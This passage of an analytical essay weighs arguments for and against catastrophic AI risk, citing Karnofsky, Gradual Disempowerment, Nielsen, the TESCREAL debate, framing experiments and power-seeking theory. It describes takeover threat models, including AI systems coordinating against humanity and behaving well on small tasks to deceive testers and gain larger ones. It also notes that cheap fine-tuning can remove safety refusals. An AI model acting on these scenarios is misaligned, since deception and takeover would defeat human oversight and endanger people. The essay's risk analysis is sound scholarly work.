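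None of these steps involves dismantling a planet or caring about the far future. Without either, the argument still supports the conclusion that if AI systems worked together to defeat humanity, they could succeed, and everyone might end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. Karnofsky deliberately sets aside why they would try, and asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate against them. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because if half the copies sided with their owners, numbers alone would no longer decide the outcome.

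### An economy that no longer needs people

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any attack, because companies and governments would gradually stop needing them.

The argument starts from the claim that modern societies serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. Societies also can't run without people, which gives those in charge a reason to look after them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and workers' share of national income stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and to fight, which is partly why they built schools and extended the vote.

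If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, both reasons weaken. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Workers lose their wages, and with them most of their influence as consumers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that have grown rich by replacing people can then spend money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

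Kulveit and colleagues divide the argument into six claims. None refers to converting matter, and only the last concerns humanity's long-term potential, because in it they call the result an existential catastrophe. Even without that description, the conclusion is that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps to keep themselves alive.

Something like computronium appears in a milder version of the scenario, in which people remain comfortable while almost all economic activity goes into AI operations, such as "building vast computing infrastructure" for calculations that no human understands. This would happen without a superintelligence planning it. The infrastructure is only an example of where the money might go, and the argument would be just as strong if the money went into rockets instead.

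In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. This resembles the claim that a superintelligence would take everyone's matter, except that here the AI systems compete for farmland and power stations, and pay for them. Even if resources were plentiful, businesses might find AI customers more profitable and stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to mass unemployment, and people then can't afford what they need to survive.

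The argument passes the test, though it may still be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while humanity gradually loses power. But hundreds of millions of people without incomes might disrupt the factories and power grids that this progress depends on. Voters would also have years to tax AI profits and share them out while governments still needed their support. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution or a basic income could keep people well off, but they doubt that people would keep much say over what the economy was for.

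### An obedient machine in the wrong hands

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody lost control of it. He imagines a superintelligence that obeys a member of a doomsday cult who asks it to design and help release a virus that spreads as fast as measles and kills as often as Ebola.

Some people do want this kind of thing. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987, attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some of them scientists and engineers. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed far fewer, largely because its members weren't competent enough. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give groups like this the competence they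 lack.

Developers train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect this safeguard to last. Armed forces and open-source programmers may set different limits, and removing a safeguard can be cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

Nielsen's argument needs four premises:

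1. Superintelligence makes dangerous technologies much easier to discover and build.
2. At least one of them is cheap and deadly enough for a small group to kill most of humanity.
3. Someone would use it.
4. Safeguards and institutions would fail to stop them.

None of these premises involves converting matter or the far future, so the argument is unaffected if matter is left alone, and its conclusion is mass death. The second premise is the most doubtful. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and acknowledges that nobody knows of one today. He thinks the best objection is to the fourth premise, since societies could control virus-making equipment and would have superintelligence to help defend them. He replies that institutions usually adapt after a problem appears, and that this technology might advance too quickly for that.

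Nielsen argued in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that an entirely obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on behalf of Vladimir Putin or a new Aum Shinrikyo. He therefore sees the main danger as the power that AI confers, whoever or whatever wields it. He thinks people have focused so much on machines escaping control that anyone who finds this implausible may dismiss the danger altogether. Insisting on computronium carries the same risk, because listeners have to accept even more before they take the danger seriously.

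### What officials and companies say they fear

The people now trying to influence AI policy mostly describe the danger without mentioning planets. The broadest official survey is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, who had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers eight kinds of risk:

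- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The list doesn't include matter conversion, but it has some counterpart to each of the four arguments above. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, were also in the survey's writing group.

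*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of leading AI companies, is much narrower. It warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, their capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such progress. The letter's statement doesn't mention matter conversion, extinction or any particular weapon. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on the letter's support the day after its publication. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

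Amodei has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which names four risks: losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) returns to the first three and proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators who work inside the company. Legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and include measures to slow the most advanced development. None of the five principles concerns what a superintelligence might eventually do with matter.

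People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can also agree on such measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. He still agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond federal safety rules and that AI companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

These documents show that people can make a serious case for regulating AI, or slowing it down, without mentioning computronium. They leave out matter conversion, but that isn't evidence that it won't happen. A letter that needs more than a thousand signatures has to omit anything many signatories would dispute, and a law has to deal with things an inspector can check.

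Amodei has given a reason for leaving such scenarios out. In his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he advised writers to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, such as talk of uploaded minds and space exploration, because he thought this tone made people take the claims less seriously, even when the technology was possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) made a similar complaint about warnings of disaster. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without enough evidence, which he thought made a backlash inevitable.

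This is advice about presentation, and an idea can sound like science fiction and still be correct. Amodei himself opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*, in which an astronomer prepares to meet aliens. But his advice carries some weight because he thinks AI is dangerous and has spent years trying to persuade governments of it.

### Why would it harm anyone?

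Someone who defends the matter-conversion argument can reply that the case now lacks an important part, an account of what a superintelligence wants resources for. Without it, people are powerless but perhaps alive and well under Carlsmith's premises, and under Karnofsky's, machines could kill everyone but have no reason to. A listener will ask why the machines would harm anybody. The extinction argument's answer is that they want the matter and energy for something else.

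This reply succeeds against Karnofsky's argument if that argument is considered alone. He says that anyone who believes AI systems could defeat humanity should already be worried, because so few things could end civilisation even if they tried. That is a good reason to investigate what such systems would want before building them, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. A country with nuclear weapons could devastate its allies, and nobody regards this as evidence that it will. Karnofsky also discusses the possibility that misaligned AI would not kill everyone in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

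Carlsmith has a better answer, because he gives a motive for violence that doesn't depend on using anyone's atoms. People might try to switch an AI system off, or compete with it for power. Whatever the system's goals, it could then have a reason to harm them, much as a government has a reason to crush a rebellion.

This motive explains deaths during a takeover better than it explains extinction. Once the system had won, the survivors might pose little threat to it. They would all die only if it kept treating them as dangerous or ruined the conditions they needed to live. Carlsmith mentions the second possibility when he lists indifference to food, water, air and a habitable climate among the ways AI systems could destroy people. The reply is partly right here, because a system would be unlikely to ruin the climate through indifference unless it was using resources on an enormous scale. But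 it wouldn't have to build computers or use matter from other planets, since the waste heat from any industry on that scale would be enough to ruin the climate.

The reply fails against the other two arguments because people supply the motives in both, so neither depends on a superintelligence's ultimate goals. In Nielsen's scenario, the cultist wants everyone dead, and the machine need not have goals of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies want profits and governments want growth, and the harm comes from what they stop doing for people.

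A takeover would be worth preventing even if it didn't end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Most people would want to avoid that even if they were sure of being fed. How bad it would be depends on how the AI systems treated people, and researchers disagree about how many would survive a takeover.

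Nielsen explains why nobody can fully satisfy people who ask exactly how a superintelligence would do so much harm. If people can already describe a method in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Anyone who thinks of a workable method also has good reason to keep it secret. A story about planets turning into computers doesn't solve this problem, because it only describes what a machine might do after it had won.

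## The case that such scenarios are a distraction

Some critics argue that even discussing machines that turn planets into computers does harm. They make three charges, often together: that such talk reveals the ideology of the people racing to build powerful AI, that the reasoning behind it is poor, and that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Each charge could be true even if the others were false, and each needs different evidence. Exposing someone's ideology doesn't refute their argument, and a sound argument could still distract people from something more urgent.

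### Seven ideologies in one acronym

The best-known version of the charge about ideology is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined goal that usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can. They attribute this to a group of overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL.

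| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should carry people past their biological limits. |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, committed to perpetual progress and self-transformation. |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon change the world faster than people can follow. |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology, upload their minds and spread through space. |
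| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better. Yudkowsky founded the community devoted to this. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument that the seven TESCREAL ideologies should be treated as one movement because their members overlap and they share a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also accuse them of discriminatory attitudes, especially a fixation on IQ, and point out that sympathetic billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars to the cause.

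The most serious allegation is that the seven ideologies descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, in what Gebru and Torres call the first wave. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, and they see the seven ideologies as its clearest example. Transhumanism links the two waves. One of its early advocates, the biologist Julian Huxley, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

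Planet-sized computers are central to this account. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in 2023 before the paper came out, Torres describes the paradise the movement hopes for, in which immortal "posthumans" colonise the universe and vast numbers of digital people live in simulations on these computers. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate of at least $10^{58}$ such people. A superintelligence would be the most direct way to build this paradise, but a misaligned one could ruin it permanently. Torres thinks this is why the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, and Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped, can disagree so fiercely while hoping for the same future.

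Gebru and Torres also make an argument about testing. Engineers can test a system built for one job because they know what it is supposed to do. But according to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Nobody can write the tests without a full list of what such a system should and shouldn't do, and nobody can produce that list. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also objects to AGI as a goal, on the grounds that it makes it harder for researchers to justify what they study. Neither argument depends on a view about eugenics. The argument about testing is also close to what many AI safety researchers fear, although Gebru and Torres regard much of AI safety as part of the problem.

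### What an idea's ancestry can show

Ozy Brennan answers the charge in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, but concedes that the label describes something real. Andreessen and Yudkowsky share assumptions that most people don't, such as that human minds aren't special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

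But people who share some background assumptions don't necessarily share a creed. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Torres's own definitions add to the problem. The Truthdig article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one part of it. The looser definition allows $2^7 - 7 - 1 = 120$ combinations of ideologies, so it could cover both an Extropian who wants to upload his mind and a longtermist who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets because effective altruists recommend it.

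Torres also argues that the bundle is dangerous because people protecting a paradise could justify almost anything. Brennan replies that there is little sign of this. Philosophers of every school discuss repellent thought experiments that they would never act on. The large funders in effective altruism split their money between people alive now and people in the far future. Most people who work on AI risk expect dangerous systems within decades, so they don't need a tiny chance of saving trillions of digital minds to motivate them. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over a factual question, whether AI might soon kill us.

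Brennan is less convincing when attacking Torres's alternative. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation, and Brennan points out that many people would die as a result, starting with premature babies in intensive care. That is a good reason not to adopt Torres's programme, but it has no bearing on whether Torres is right about why companies are building AGI.

An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Galton also gave statistics correlation and regression, and nobody proposes abandoning them because of his views on eugenics. Most ideas also have more than one origin. Bostrom traces transhumanism to the Enlightenment and Francis Bacon, and he can be right even if Huxley was as important to it as Gebru and Torres believe. The energy needed to take Earth apart doesn't depend on who calculates it, and a reader can check each of Carlsmith's premises without knowing anything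 about his social circle.

The origins of a claim matter more when it has to be taken largely on trust. If someone says that AGI is inevitable, estimates when it will arrive, or says that a universe of digital minds would be wonderful, it is useful to know that they have hoped for that future since they were teenagers. This is a reason to look for other evidence and to ask people outside the movement what they want. Brennan agrees about asking outsiders and would like the discussion to include more people who didn't grow up on science fiction.

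### What the charge shows about motives

Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about the people who founded and funded the leading companies. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. The Truthdig article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that safe AGI matters because "galaxies are indeed at risk". Altman also signed up with a company that aims to preserve people's brains for uploading. Musk has talked in similar terms of a sentient sun. Some of these people held cosmic ambitions before there was much money in AI, so they did not need to invent them to impress investors.

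That doesn't make ideology the main force behind the race. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working towards AGI don't share the ideologies, and Brennan notes that many have never heard of them. Nobody has found a way to measure how much slower the work would be if its leaders had no interest in colonizing space. A system that can do most paid work would be worth a fortune to someone who cares only about money, so the race would probably continue without the ideologies, though it might have started later.

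In later work, Torres (2025) asks whether some developers would mind if AI replaced us. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* describes a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on creating a "worthy successor" to humankind. Its host, Daniel Faggella, said that researchers from all the top Western AI laboratories attended. Computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports meeting many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humans. Torres also quotes Google co-founder Larry Page as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, though that wording comes from physicist Max Tegmark's account of a conversation with Page.

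This evidence is anecdotal. Faggella was describing his own guests, who may have come out of curiosity, and Lanier was giving an impression. Jacobin (2025) introduces an interview with Torres by attributing the wish to replace biological humans to "many Silicon Valley leaders", but "many" could mean a dozen people or half the industry. The evidence establishes that some influential people hold this view, but not how common it is among those who decide what to build.

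Torres includes Yudkowsky among the "digital eugenicists" because Yudkowsky once said he would trade all of humanity for godlike beings who cared about each other and enjoyed themselves, if that were the only reliable way to get them. But he has spent years trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, because he expects the result to be nothing like those beings. Treating him and Page as allies obscures their disagreement about whether to build one, which matters most to people alive today.

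Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who counts posthumans as part of "humanity" can sincerely promise to prevent human extinction and still be untroubled by the death of every *Homo sapiens*. Hans Moravec was open about holding this view. A developer who promises to keep humanity safe may not disclose it, so it is fair to ask which kind of extinction they mean to prevent.

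If Torres is right about developers' motives, the case for controlling AI is stronger. A company has less reason to prevent machines from replacing us if its leaders would be content with that, and outsiders have more reason to check its work. Torres and Yudkowsky distrust each other's values, but both want to stop the race to build AGI.

### Clever cats and literal machines

Critics can argue that the scenarios rest on bad reasoning without explaining who believes them. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, did this in a funny 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He set out Bostrom's argument fairly, then made a series of short objections.

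In one of them, Cegłowski imagines Albert Einstein trying to get a cat into a carrier. Einstein's intelligence is no help, because the cat won't listen to reason. Cegłowski concludes that being much cleverer than someone doesn't give you control over them. He is right about a single conversation, but people do get cats to the vet, using carriers and thick gloves, and as a group they decide where cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. The argument for AI takeover concerns this kind of power. In Karnofsky's version, humanity faces hundreds of millions of organised workers rather than one persuasive genius.

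Cegłowski also doubted that a mind complex enough to outwit everyone would care about only one thing, such as paperclips. He may be right, in which case nobody should take the paperclip maximiser literally. A machine could still have many complicated interests and not care about people, but the more things it cared about, the more likely people would be among them.

Cegłowski's view of AI progress has aged badly. He observed, accurately for 2016, that AI was succeeding because engineers fed enormous amounts of data to fairly simple networks, not because programs were redesigning themselves. He also thought a machine with humanlike intelligence might need something like a long childhood among people. But developers kept the same approach, added more computing and further kinds of training, and ten years later had a system that could take a leading part in proving the Riemann hypothesis without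 having had such a childhood.

The most lasting part of Cegłowski's talk is his advice to judge the idea from outside as well as inside, by looking at the people who believe it. If a small group with an intricate argument says that the fate of the universe depends on its members, most of us would walk away without refuting the argument, and we would usually be right. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to spend time on, but it works less well when people outside the group start to agree. By 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, from AI company employees, and Bengio's international survey, from experts, both took loss of control seriously. The employees may have their own reasons for making AI sound powerful, but they aren't the small circle of enthusiasts that Cegłowski had in mind.

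### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a more systematic alternative. They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread at a similar pace. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, similarly, what an AI system can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to how soon it will change the world. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new tools slowly, for good reasons.

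They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that AI has little room to outdo skilled people at some tasks, because chance or other people's stubbornness limits how well anyone can do. They predicted that AI would not do much better than teams of trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip maximiser by arguing that an AI system has to prove itself on less important work before anyone lets it run something important. They imagine a robot that someone sends to a shop for paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Nobody would put a machine that made such mistakes in charge of a factory, so it would never get the chance to take over the solar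 system.

That is a good answer to a story about an over-literal machine, but the extinction argument doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding anything. Omohundro's chess robot and Karnofsky's copies may know exactly what people want and still pursue other goals. Such systems would buy the paperclips as intended, because behaving well in small tasks is the best way to be given larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. The outcome therefore depends on how good the tests are, and Gebru and Torres would say that no adequate test exists for such a general system.

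Slow adoption also protects us less if AI systems mainly work for the companies that build them. A hospital can take ten years to change its procedures, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day training finishes. *Pacing the Frontier* expresses this fear. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still applies to the later stages of the scenario, since covering a desert with power plants requires manufacturing and installing them. That delay would depend on how fast machines could build other machines.

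The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most people expected when the essay appeared, and that mathematics had plenty of room for performance above the human level. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's central prediction, which is about the spread of AI through the economy over decades and can't be judged after less than two years.

### Where growth stops

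Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's plans for space colonies, digital immortality and superintelligence are scientifically implausible and give very rich people an excuse to neglect Earth's problems. One of his main targets is Kurzweil's habit of extending exponential curves into the future, since exponential growth in nature always ends when something runs out.

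Becker is right about that, but turning planets and stars into computers doesn't require growth to last forever. It only has to last until there are no more planets and stars to use. Humanity now uses energy at about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. If this grew by 3 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's output after

$$\frac{\ln(1.9 \times 10^{13})}{\ln 1.03} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ years},$$

or about 44 doublings. Growth on Earth would have to stop much sooner. After 300 years of it, waste heat would equal the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and the average temperature would approach 70°C. Becker would take such a figure as proof that growth must slow down, and for a civilisation that wants to survive here he is correct. A machine that didn't need a cool planet would not have to slow down at that point.

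Other objections in the book weaken the hope but not the prediction. Becker doubts that anyone could upload a mind to a computer. If he is right, Bostrom's larger estimates of the number of future lives have no basis. But a machine could still have a use for computing power that doesn't depend on uploading.

Becker's account of AI is the part of his argument that has aged worst. He describes chatbots such as ChatGPT as engines for imitating the text of the internet, and many readers in 2025 found that fair. But an imitator of existing text could not have contributed much to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Becker may still be right that "AGI" is too vague to be a useful goal, or that these systems have no inner life, but neither point is a reason to expect them to stay harmless.

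Of these critics, Narayanan and Kapoor weaken the case for a sudden takeover the most, because they identify things that could slow it down. The three works give good reasons not to treat matter conversion as the natural endpoint of present trends, though none gives a reason to think it is impossible.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Even a sound argument could do harm if it drew attention away from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged everyone to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

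Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the US, the second 3,000 split equally between the US and the UK, and the third 4,800 in the US. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

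Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the difference between people who had read about existential risk and the control group. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

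| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
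| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, by about a quarter of a point out of five. If anything, they also made people more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. Participants thought immediate harm was more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

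Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harm would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce this result. Its reported figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, although a much smaller one remains possible.

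The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. They also don't show how a minister with one bill to pass, or an editor with one front page, would choose between risks, because participants could give every risk a high score.

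The critics are often more concerned about ministers and editors than about the public. Gebru and Torres, for example, argue that talk of existential risk helps companies avoid blame. According to Jaiswal, they think a company can call itself an AI safety organisation and still release unsafe products. To test that claim, researchers would have to track what regulators investigate and what governments fund, rather than survey the public. The official documents of 2026 are mildly reassuring, because Bengio's international review covers jobs and AI-generated abuse alongside loss of control, but a government can list a risk without acting on it.

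### Which warnings move people

A message can leave other worries intact and still fail to make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would make Americans act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling.

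Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well, with more consistent results. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. One mental health message, written as a personal story about an AI therapist, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. With only three messages per theme, weak wording can make a subject look less persuasive than it is.

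Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI improving itself seems unrealistic. And they engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives. The researchers note that nobody has experienced being "disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines", or competing with a superintelligence that builds incomprehensible megaprojects. The researchers base these explanations on studies of other subjects, and admit that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI.

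The researchers take the danger of extinction seriously and want to mobilise the public. They advise starting with harm people already recognise, then pressing for rules that would also help with larger dangers. Their main example is public anger over teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. This anger could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also be useful against a system that might escape control. They admit that politicians might stop at an age limit for chatbots.

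People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, because they felt it was up to them to retrain. Acting on a message is also harder than choosing one in a survey, and the study didn't follow up to see whether people acted.

The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose a woman rates her concern about jobs at eight out of ten and her concern about extinction at four. A frightening headline might raise the second figure to 4.3 and leave the first unchanged, which is the pattern Hoes and Gilardi found on average. If she had to choose the message more likely to make her write to her senator, she would still choose jobs, as most people did in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues. So warnings about extinction probably don't harm campaigns about bias or employment, but they are unlikely to create a mass movement on their own.

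Both studies used short messages, and a longer argument might have a different effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined how people change their minds after hearing structured arguments about the danger. Its researchers surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026, though people who choose to attend may not be typical of the public.

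Another 2026 study, *The As-If Machine* by Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, suggests that distance is an obstacle and that a storyteller can reduce it. In two experiments, some participants wrote a story with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives. Others read an expert's story on the subject or wrote with the same system about something unrelated. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

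Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effect on policy views varied more, with support rising by 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the gain for science funding was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger changes for satellites because the subject divides people less. People who knew little about a subject also tended to change more.

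The study bears on the advice to avoid the subject of extinction, though it wasn't about AI risk. If extinction is unpersuasive mainly because it feels remote, a campaigner could try to make it feel closer, for example by describing the week the reader's own city loses power. Doing the same for the dismantling of Mercury seems much harder.

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested a message about computronium, so nobody knows how people react when a warning about AI includes planets turning into computers. The idea probably puts many people off, as Amodei believes, because it is even further from everyday life than extinction. But it might hold the attention of people who find ordinary warnings dull. Researchers could test this by giving one group a warning about losing control of AI, and another group the same warning plus a paragraph about what the machines do to the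 solar system.

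## Whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth

A superintelligence with power over everyone might leave the Earth alone because it had no use for so much matter. Or it might want all the matter it could reach and still make an exception for the people living here. Theorists have tried to use mathematics to settle whether it would want that much matter. The argument about an exception is mostly about how much it would give up by sparing the Earth, which is a very small part of what it could have.

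### How much would be enough

Some goals require few resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it because that would delay the milk.

A more open-ended goal can still have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent uses computers to plan, and each doubling of its computing power improves its plans by the same amount. The value of its resources $R$ then grows with $\ln R$, and giving up a small fraction $f$ of them costs

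$$\ln R - \ln\big(R(1-f)\big) \approx f,$$

compared with a gain of about 0.69 from each doubling. For this agent, losing a billionth of its resources costs the same whether it owns one star or a whole galaxy. For a paperclip maximiser, whose gains don't shrink, the cost of giving up a billionth keeps rising as it gets richer.

Diminishing returns alone would not stop the planner, just as they would not stop a machine that keeps rechecking its proof. The planner would leave a planet alone only if taking it had some downside, or if the planner valued something about the planet as it was.

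Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, doubts that companies will build AI systems that are content with little. He argues that if OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. He adds that a lazy agent might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it. And if an AI's goals had a hundred parts, a little more energy would probably always help achieve at least one.

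That last step is a guess about how training shapes goals, and much of the argument depends on it. A system that works persistently on a problem doesn't necessarily seek more matter. It could keep working on a cancer drug without trying to turn Jupiter into a computer.

An impatient agent has less reason to want distant galaxies, which take millions or billions of years to reach, but it also has less reason to slow down for anyone's sake. If it valued everything 5 per cent less for each year of delay, waiting a month would reduce the total value by about 0.4 per cent, which is about four million times as much as a billionth.

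Competition makes AI systems with modest goals less of a safeguard. Even if most systems were like this, a few that wanted more could fill the solar system with industry unless the others stopped them. Competition also gives each system a reason to expand quickly. If every system's industry can double every ten days, one that pauses for a month will have an eighth as much industry as an equal rival that kept growing, and may then lose everything to it.

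### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the best-known mathematical support for the idea that agents with very different goals would want power. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always acts to collect as much reward as possible. They then asked what such an agent would usually do if nobody knew which states had high rewards.

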